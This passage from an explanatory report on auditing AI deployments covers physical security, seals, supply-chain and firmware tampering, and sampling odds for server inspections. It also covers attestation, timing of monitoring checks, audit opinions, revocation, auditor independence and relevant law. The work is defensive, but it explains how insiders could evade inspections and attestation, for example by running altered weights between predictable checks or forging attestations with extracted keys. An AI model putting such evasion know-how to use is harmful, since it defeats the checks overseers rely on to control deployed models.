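If the chips can't stop a technician, the building has to. The SL5 draft bases its most sensitive areas, called Red Zones, on the rules for rooms where the US government handles secret intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues require:

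- walls, floor and ceiling that form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety rules require them;
- entrances with two interlocking doors, checks of identity by more than one method, and sensors that detect a second person following the first;
- alarms on every entrance, and motion sensors inside;
- shielding against stray radio signals, filtered power supplies, and no wireless equipment;
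- protected and alarmed conduits for cables that carry traffic from the weight stores out of the area.

The alarm rules allow guards five minutes to respond if sensitive material is in the open, and 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. Schneier quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. An intruder already at the rack might therefore finish before the guards arrived, though the guards would know which room to search. Reaching and opening the rack would also take the intruder time.

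An authorised technician sets off no alarm, so the draft's rules on pairs and escorts matter more against insiders. An escort has to stay with the visitor throughout, and the company has to record everything the visitor does. If 5 per cent of the hypothetical operator's servers needed a repair each year, there would be 1,000 visits. At half an hour each, a second person would spend 500 hours a year watching, which an operator of this size could staff.

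But the second person has to know what to look for. An escort who cannot tell a memory module from an interposer may watch someone install an interposer without objecting. The auditor can test this by asking a technician to fit a harmless, marked part to a spare server while the usual escort watches. The auditor can also have the technician try to leave with a marked drive. The managers who approve these tests should not warn the escort or the guards.

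The draft lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve its Red Zones. Their signature is not independent evidence, so the auditor has to inspect the rooms. The auditor also needs to know which government rules the company adopted, because the draft allows a smaller set if the company's main concern is theft rather than sabotage.

The invented operator could not adopt the whole draft. Thiergart and colleagues designed it for a network with no outside connections, whereas this operator answers ten million requests a day from the public. The operator could still use the rules for doors, alarms and escorts. Continuous walls and radio shielding are much harder to add to a building already full of servers, and an operator that rents space may not have the right to install them.

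### Seals and the supply chain

A tamper-evident seal across a server's case shows that someone has opened it, provided that person could not replace the seal. If the technician who repairs the server has spare blank seals, the auditor learns very little from an intact one. The operator should therefore number and photograph each seal, and somebody other than the technician should keep the spares and apply a new one after each repair.

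The auditor can then compare broken and replaced seals with the repair records. Suppose the operator recorded 1,000 repairs in a year but technicians used 1,012 new seals. The 12 extra seals may have innocent explanations, such as replacing damaged ones, but the auditor now has a short list of servers to inspect first.

Unlike the strongest HSMs, ordinary servers do not erase their keys when someone opens them. Many can log that the case was opened, but the log may be stored in the management controller, where an administrator might delete it. Thiergart and colleagues want future AI chips to protect their processing cores and memory from physical tampering. They note that chipmakers need years to develop such features, so an operator cannot add them before a release.

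Someone may also tamper with a server before it reaches the building, in which case a seal the operator adds later will not reveal the change. Thiergart and colleagues recommend lists of approved manufacturers, more than one supplier where possible, security requirements that also bind subcontractors, and tests for counterfeit or altered parts. An operator can make it harder to target a particular delivery by buying servers from general stock, without telling the supplier which ones will hold the weights.

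Shen and Qin warn that someone could install malicious firmware on an AMD Milan server before its owner receives it, and that the main operating system would still start normally. AMD recommends manually overwriting the firmware with an official copy. The auditor can select some newly delivered servers and read the firmware directly from each firmware chip, because software on an altered server might present a clean copy.

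Stolen attestation keys are another risk. Sakurai suggests resetting Intel servers when they arrive, so that nobody can use previously extracted keys to forge attestations. A reset would not change the root secret in AMD's Milan processors, because AMD fixes it in the chip during manufacture. If the operator suspects that someone has extracted that secret, it should replace the processor.

### Inspecting a sample of servers

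An auditor cannot open 20,000 servers in four weeks and so has to choose a sample. Suppose somebody has altered 20 of them. If the auditor inspects *n* servers at random, the chance of selecting at least one altered server is approximately:

1 − (1 − *n*/20,000)²⁰

The middle columns below compare a perfect inspection with one that overlooks half of all alterations. The hours assume 30 minutes for each server.

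| Servers inspected | Chance of finding one if inspectors miss nothing | Chance if they miss half | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 14% | 150 |
| 1,000 | 64% | 40% | 500 |
| 2,800 | 95% | 77% | 1,400 |
| 5,600 | 99.9% | 95% | 2,800 |

Inspecting 300 of the 20,000 servers would take one person almost the whole audit. Even a perfect inspector would probably find nothing in that sample, so a clean result would be poor evidence that all the servers were sound.

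The chance of missing an alteration depends on its type. An inspector with a photograph of an untouched server has a reasonable chance of noticing an interposer, but could not see a change inside a sealed chip. A second inspector with the same photograph or a larger sample would not help, because the method cannot detect that kind of change.

Good repair and seal records can reduce the number of servers an auditor needs to inspect. If all 20 altered servers are among 1,000 that reliable records show technicians have opened since delivery, the auditor would need to inspect only about 140 of those 1,000 for a 95 per cent chance of selecting an altered one. An insider who could open a server without breaking its seal would defeat this method, so the auditor should also inspect some servers that nobody appears to have opened.

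One altered server is much harder to find. A sample of 300 has a 1.5 per cent chance of including it, and the auditor would have to inspect 19,000 for a 95 per cent chance. This is a serious weakness because an attacker needs to extract an attestation key from only one server.

The device may also be removed before an inspection. Suppose a technician leaves an interposer in one server for two days, and the auditor makes 12 unannounced visits a year on random dates, inspecting 300 of the 20,000 servers each time. The chance that any visit finds the device is roughly 12 × 2/365 × 300/20,000, or one in a thousand. Inspections are better at finding permanent alterations, so the operator still needs the escort and the door records to deal with brief ones.

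Unannounced visits remain useful because staff cannot prepare for them. The auditor should choose the servers on arrival and measure the time between reaching the gate and opening the first rack. If checking identities and finding an escort takes two hours, a dishonest technician has time to remove a device. Visiting both sites on the same day makes it harder to hide a server by moving it. The auditor should also count the machines, because checking only those in the operator's inventory would miss an unlisted one.

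To find changes inside a chip, inspectors may have to take it apart and compare it under a microscope with one they trust. Brundage and colleagues include this kind of test in their highest assurance level. The test destroys the chip, so large random samples are rarely affordable. If each of the invented operator's servers cost $200,000, destroying 300 would cost $60 million and give no more than a 26 per cent chance of finding one of the 20.

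Destructive tests make more sense when a supplier may have altered many parts in one delivery. If 10 per cent of a batch of network cards contained a modified chip, an auditor who tested 29 cards at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one modified card. The operator could buy 29 extra cards and let the auditor choose which to destroy after the batch had arrived. The auditor would also need a trustworthy card for comparison, preferably from a different delivery, because two cards from the same batch might match only because both had been modified.

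## Issuing the certificate and keeping it valid

The auditor's findings rarely all agree. At the invented operator, an inspection of 300 servers might find nothing wrong, while an access test shows that one backup administrator, acting alone, can restore altered weights. The auditor must combine such results into a single opinion on the agreed claim and state how long readers can rely on it.

### Four possible opinions

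Financial auditors choose among four forms of opinion, which also suit security claims. The examples below use the earlier claim about a single administrator and altered weights, which covers 1 March to 31 May.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Example at the invented operator |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The evidence supports the whole claim | Every attempt to bypass approval failed, and every change in the records had two approvers |
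| Qualified | The evidence supports the claim, apart from a limited exception | One site lost nine days of session logs |
| Adverse | The evidence shows that the claim is false | An administrator restored altered weights from a backup, and nobody received an alert |
| Withheld | The auditor could not get enough evidence either way | The administrators can edit all the logs, and nobody else has a copy |

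A company's accounts can be fair overall despite small errors, but one successful attempt disproves a claim that *no* administrator could do something. The auditor should not issue a qualified opinion that treats the backup route as a limited exception, because a dishonest administrator would use that route.

If the operator closes the backup route on 20 May, the claim about March to May is still false. The auditor can give an opinion on a new claim that starts on 20 May, but would have only 12 days of evidence. The operator might instead ask to exclude backups from the claim. The auditor could then truthfully give an unqualified opinion, but the claim would omit the easiest attack, so the auditor should either refuse or state the exclusion right beside the opinion.

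### A certificate for the invented deployment

Suppose the operator closed the backup route before March and extended the claim to cover the system prompt. A four-week audit is too short for this claim, so the auditor worked from February to June. The only serious gap was the nine days of missing logs. The auditor might issue this certificate, with the hashes shortened:

| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
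| Opinion | Qualified. The claim held, except that we give no opinion on the southern site from 1 to 9 March, because the operator lost its session logs. |
| Claim | Between 1 March and 31 May, no administrator acting alone could make any server run altered model weights or an altered system prompt, unless a second administrator approved the change or the security team received an alert within ten minutes. |
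| Assurance | Moderate (AAL-2) |
| Hashes on 31 May | Weights b81e, system prompt 47d0, serving software c35a |
| Sites | Northern (12,000 servers) and southern (8,000 servers) |
| Attackers covered | Any one of the 40 administrators, with the accounts and permissions they held at the time |
| Attackers not covered | People acting together, researchers who trained the model, suppliers, and anyone who physically interferes with a server |
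| Assumptions | The hardware is genuine, nobody has extracted its attestation keys, the security team is honest, and the operator's managers did not deceive us. |
| Residual risks | The weights may contain a backdoor that somebody planted before the operator signed them. Users could receive altered answers for ten minutes before an alert. We did not examine theft. |
| Expiry | 30 September, unless we suspend or revoke the certificate earlier |
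| Events that void it | The operator serves other weights, uses another site, loses control of a signing key, lets one person bypass approval, or refuses us access. |

The operator's marketing department might shorten it to this:

> Independent auditors have certified that our AI is secure against insiders and physical access.

The part about physical access is false, because the auditor assumed that nobody had interfered with the servers. The part about insiders would lead most readers to think that the certificate covers theft and collusion. The sentence also omits the dates, so the operator could leave it on its website for years. A short version can be accurate:

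> Auditors found that, from March to May, no single administrator could secretly alter the model. This finding excludes nine days at one site, which they could not check. They did not examine theft, collusion or physical attacks.

The auditor can write this version and make it a condition of the contract that the operator uses no other summary.

### Changes that require another look

An audit opinion covering March to May is not evidence of what happened in July, so anyone who relies on the certificate then is inferring that the controls still work and nothing important has changed. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors attach explicit conditions to their findings, and that a finding lapse automatically when one of its key assumptions stops being true.

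| Change | What it puts in doubt | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | All the tests of the model, and the recorded hash | Examine the new training records and test with fresh prompts |
| New system prompt | Tests of the model's behaviour | Confirm both approvals and rerun a short set of tests |
| New firmware | The reports that servers send about themselves | Check where it came from and add its measurement to the approved list |
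| New site | Everything about the building, network and local staff | Visit before any server there receives the weights |
| New administrator | The list of people who can reach the system | Recompute the access graph and check the person's old permissions |
| New key | Signatures or encryption that depend on it | Witness its creation, and suspend the certificate if somebody may have copied the old key |

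Suppose the operator changes its prompt every week and its firmware every month, replaces six administrators a year, and releases new weights four times a year. That makes 74 changes a year. If each one voided the certificate, a certificate would last about five days on average.

The auditor can avoid this by certifying the process for routine changes. A new prompt would then be covered if two people approved it and its hash appeared in the witnessed log. This approach doesn't suit new weights or new sites, because evidence about the old ones reveals little about the new ones.

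Urgent firmware security fixes need an exception, because an operator that would lose its certificate by installing one has a reason to delay it. The certificate could allow the operator to install the fix immediately and give the auditor seven days to check it.

The operator also has a reason not to report changes, so the auditor should run a program that compares each new hash in the operator's witnessed logs with the certificate. The program would not detect a change that never reached the logs, so the auditor still needs to check the servers themselves occasionally.

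### How revocation reaches the people who rely on it

Once customers have downloaded a certificate, the auditor cannot take it back. A revocation notice on the auditor's website reaches only people who check the site again.

More reliably, the auditor can regularly publish a short signed statement that the certificate is still valid. A bank that uses the model can have its software check for a current statement before sending a request. If the auditor signs a new statement every day and each lasts 24 hours, the bank could keep relying on a revoked certificate for up to a day, and for 12 hours on average. Hourly statements would cut the maximum to one hour.

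The bank must decide what its software should do when no statement arrives. If the software carries on, an insider can hide a revocation by blocking the statement. If it stops, a fault at the auditor's office can interrupt the bank's business. A bank that uses the model to approve payments might choose to stop, whereas one that uses it to summarise meetings might accept a few hours' delay.

The auditor should also notify customers and regulators directly, from a contact list that the operator does not control. A useful notice gives both the date the certificate was revoked and the date it became unreliable. If the auditor learns in August that somebody copied a signing key in June, customers may need to recheck two months of answers.

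### How often to check

Suppose an insider replaces the model on every server for one hour. The auditor checks all the servers once a day, at a random moment, and always recognises an altered model. The chance that the check falls within that hour is 1/24, or about 4 per cent. If the insider does the same thing every day for a week, the chance of at least one detection is:

1 − (23/24)⁷ ≈ 26 per cent

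The chance of detection would reach 95 per cent after 71 days of this. More frequent checks help a great deal, but their timing matters too.

| Timing of checks | One-hour substitution, once | Every day for a week |
|---|---|---|
| One random check a day | 4% | 26% |
| 24 checks a day, each at an independent random time | 64% | 99.9% |
| One check at a random moment in each clock hour | At least 75% | At least 99.99% |

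A check every hour, on the hour, would catch any substitution that lasted a full hour. But an insider who knew the timetable could run the altered model for 59 minutes between checks with no risk of detection. Checking at a random moment within each hour removes that safe period.

These figures also depend on checking every server. If the daily check covered 100 of the 20,000 servers and the insider altered only one, the chance of catching a single one-hour substitution would fall to 1 in 4,800.

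Attestation does not depend on luck if the operator requires it whenever a server loads a model. An insider who wants to run altered weights, even for one minute, still has to load them, and the server should reject them as long as the measured software checks the weights and nobody has extracted a signing key.

Repeating the attestation every five minutes may add little assurance, because each report might only repeat the measurement taken at the server's last restart. A computer could check the 5.76 million reports that the 20,000 servers would send each day. But if 200 servers restart each day in rotation, a measurement could be 100 days old and would not reveal an attacker who had broken in since. To reduce this risk, the operator can restart servers more often, and the auditor can recompute a random sample of users' answers.

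### Who pays and who chooses the evidence

The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who gives an adverse opinion may lose next year's contract, and other companies may hear about it.

The company can also hire several auditors and publish only the most favourable opinion. Suppose the invented operator still had its open backup route, and each auditor had an independent 30 per cent chance of missing it. If the operator hired three auditors, there would be a 66 per cent chance that at least one missed the route. A public register that listed each audit before work began would at least show readers that two opinions were missing.

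Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit work and the companies they audit, in either direction. They also call for standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and for new ways to pay auditors, such as through a group of customers or an insurer. However, an insurer that had already sold the operator a policy might not want the audit to find problems. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and might gain from more auditing, but these proposals would restrict auditors too.

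Advance notice makes even a well-paid and independent auditor less likely to catch tampering. Suppose an insider runs an altered model for one month of the year. An auditor who arrives unannounced on a random day has about an 8 per cent chance of coming while it is running. With two weeks' notice, the insider can restore the original before the visit, and the chance falls to almost nothing. The contract should therefore let the auditor start some checks within hours.

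An operator can also mislead the auditor by choosing what to show them. If the operator picks which 60 of 10,000 sessions are reviewed, the auditor learns very little about the other 9,940, even if all 60 are clean. The auditor should draw the sample after the operator has committed to a full list of sessions. Such a list may be incomplete, so the auditor needs to compare it with records from other sources. Similarly, if purchase invoices show 20,060 servers and the inventory lists 20,000, the auditor should ask where the other 60 are.

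Before issuing an opinion, the auditor should let the operator correct factual errors in the draft. This can turn into negotiation over the conclusions. If the auditor records each requested change and the reason for accepting or rejecting it, a later reviewer can see whether that happened.

### The auditor's access as a new route

An auditor who can examine everything becomes an insider. If the hypothetical operator gave eight auditors the same rights as its administrators, the number of people with those rights would rise from 40 to 48. On the earlier assumption that each person has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to cheat, the chance that at least one is willing would rise from 33 to 38 per cent.

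Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) studied this problem for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They consulted 39 experts and rated how much each kind of access by outside evaluators could contribute to different attacks. The table gives some of their ratings, with examples from the audit described here.

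| Access | Why the auditor might want it | Risks that RUSI rates high |
|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | To test behaviour | Finding ways past the safety controls |
| Reading the model's internals | To search for backdoors | Theft, accidental exposure |
| Changing the model's internals | To test how the model responds to further training | Tampering, removal of safety controls, access that continues after the audit |
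| Previous test results | To see what the developer already knew | Accidental exposure |
| Serving infrastructure | To test servers and attestation | Stolen credentials, access that continues after the audit |

Hurel and colleagues consider write access to the model's internals the most dangerous kind of access. An auditor seldom needs it on the live system, since most tests that require it work equally well on a separate copy that the operator deletes afterwards. Even ordinary prompting carries some risk, because a competitor could train an imitation on large numbers of the model's answers.

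The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project. However, Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions and for matching controls to the risk of each kind of access.

In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta could not withdraw those copies by closing the researchers' accounts. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen login tokens from a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases, and had used the tokens to copy large amounts of data. An auditor's monitoring program could expose an operator to the same kind of attack if it kept permanent access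 to the operator's systems.

Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators only the access each task needs, require hardware security keys, and make credentials expire automatically. Evaluators should work with weights only in an environment from which they cannot export anything. Developers should also assess an evaluator's own security before granting access. After the audit, the hypothetical operator should check that the auditors' credentials no longer work, as it would for anyone else who leaves.

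The auditor's working papers also need protection, because they may list every weakness the audit found, including those the operator has not yet fixed. Anyone who stole the papers of a firm with several AI clients would learn how to attack all of those clients. The firm could keep each client's papers on that client's premises, but it should store hashes of them elsewhere so that the client cannot rewrite them undetected.

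### What the law requires

California, Illinois and the EU have rules that deal with insiders, but none requires a developer to get a certificate like the one above before release.

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) applies the main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers theft and tampering, including by insiders.

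The law lets developers choose their own security practices, so a company could comply with fairly weak ones. A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can pursue, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The law does not define "unreleased". Weights that customers use through an online service are probably unreleased, because nobody outside the company can download them, but a developer might argue that the duty ends when the model goes on sale.

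The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the EU classes as posing systemic risk. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that these developers must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. They must run background checks on employees and contractors who might get read or write access to unreleased weights, train staff to recognise insider threats, and check training data for signs of tampering. The chapter also calls for regular site inspections for unauthorised people or devices.

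Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but the EU AI Act's obligations apply either way. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance by other means, and that the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026. The code also requires outside evaluators to test models, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, but testing a model's behavior doesn't audit who can change the model.

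Illinois has gone furthest on audits with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York law have no equivalent audit duty. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The Act uses the same wording as California's law on securing unreleased weights, and includes this in the audit.

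Several provisions address the weaknesses described above:

- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the findings.
- The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, although the developer may restrict copying and note-taking.
- The lead auditor must sign a report that describes the methods, any conflicts of interest and any material departures from the law's requirements.
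- The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The developer still chooses the auditor and can switch to a more lenient one the next year. The audit is annual, so a company could release a model months before anyone examined its controls. Earlier criticism that auditors will check only whether companies follow their own plans is mostly right. But the Act also requires a detailed assessment of internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), which may let an auditor report that a control is poor. Latham & Watkins put the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

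Customers cannot rely on these state laws to learn when a certificate has become unreliable. In both states, theft or alteration of weights is in itself a reportable safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If an administrator sold a copy of the invented operator's weights and nobody had yet been harmed, neither law would normally require the operator to report it. The audit contract therefore needs to require the operator to tell the auditor promptly about any suspected theft or tampering.

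On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and it is not legally enforceable. It probably could not replace the Illinois audit, because the Illinois Act accepts a federal substitute only if it *requires* independent audits.

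Earlier that month, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who is there all year could observe far more than one who visits for four weeks, and insiders would find it harder to wait for them to leave. But such an evaluator also needs the kind of lasting access that Hurel and colleagues warn about. The company can also end the arrangement when the evaluator finds something embarrassing, unless a contract or law prevents it.
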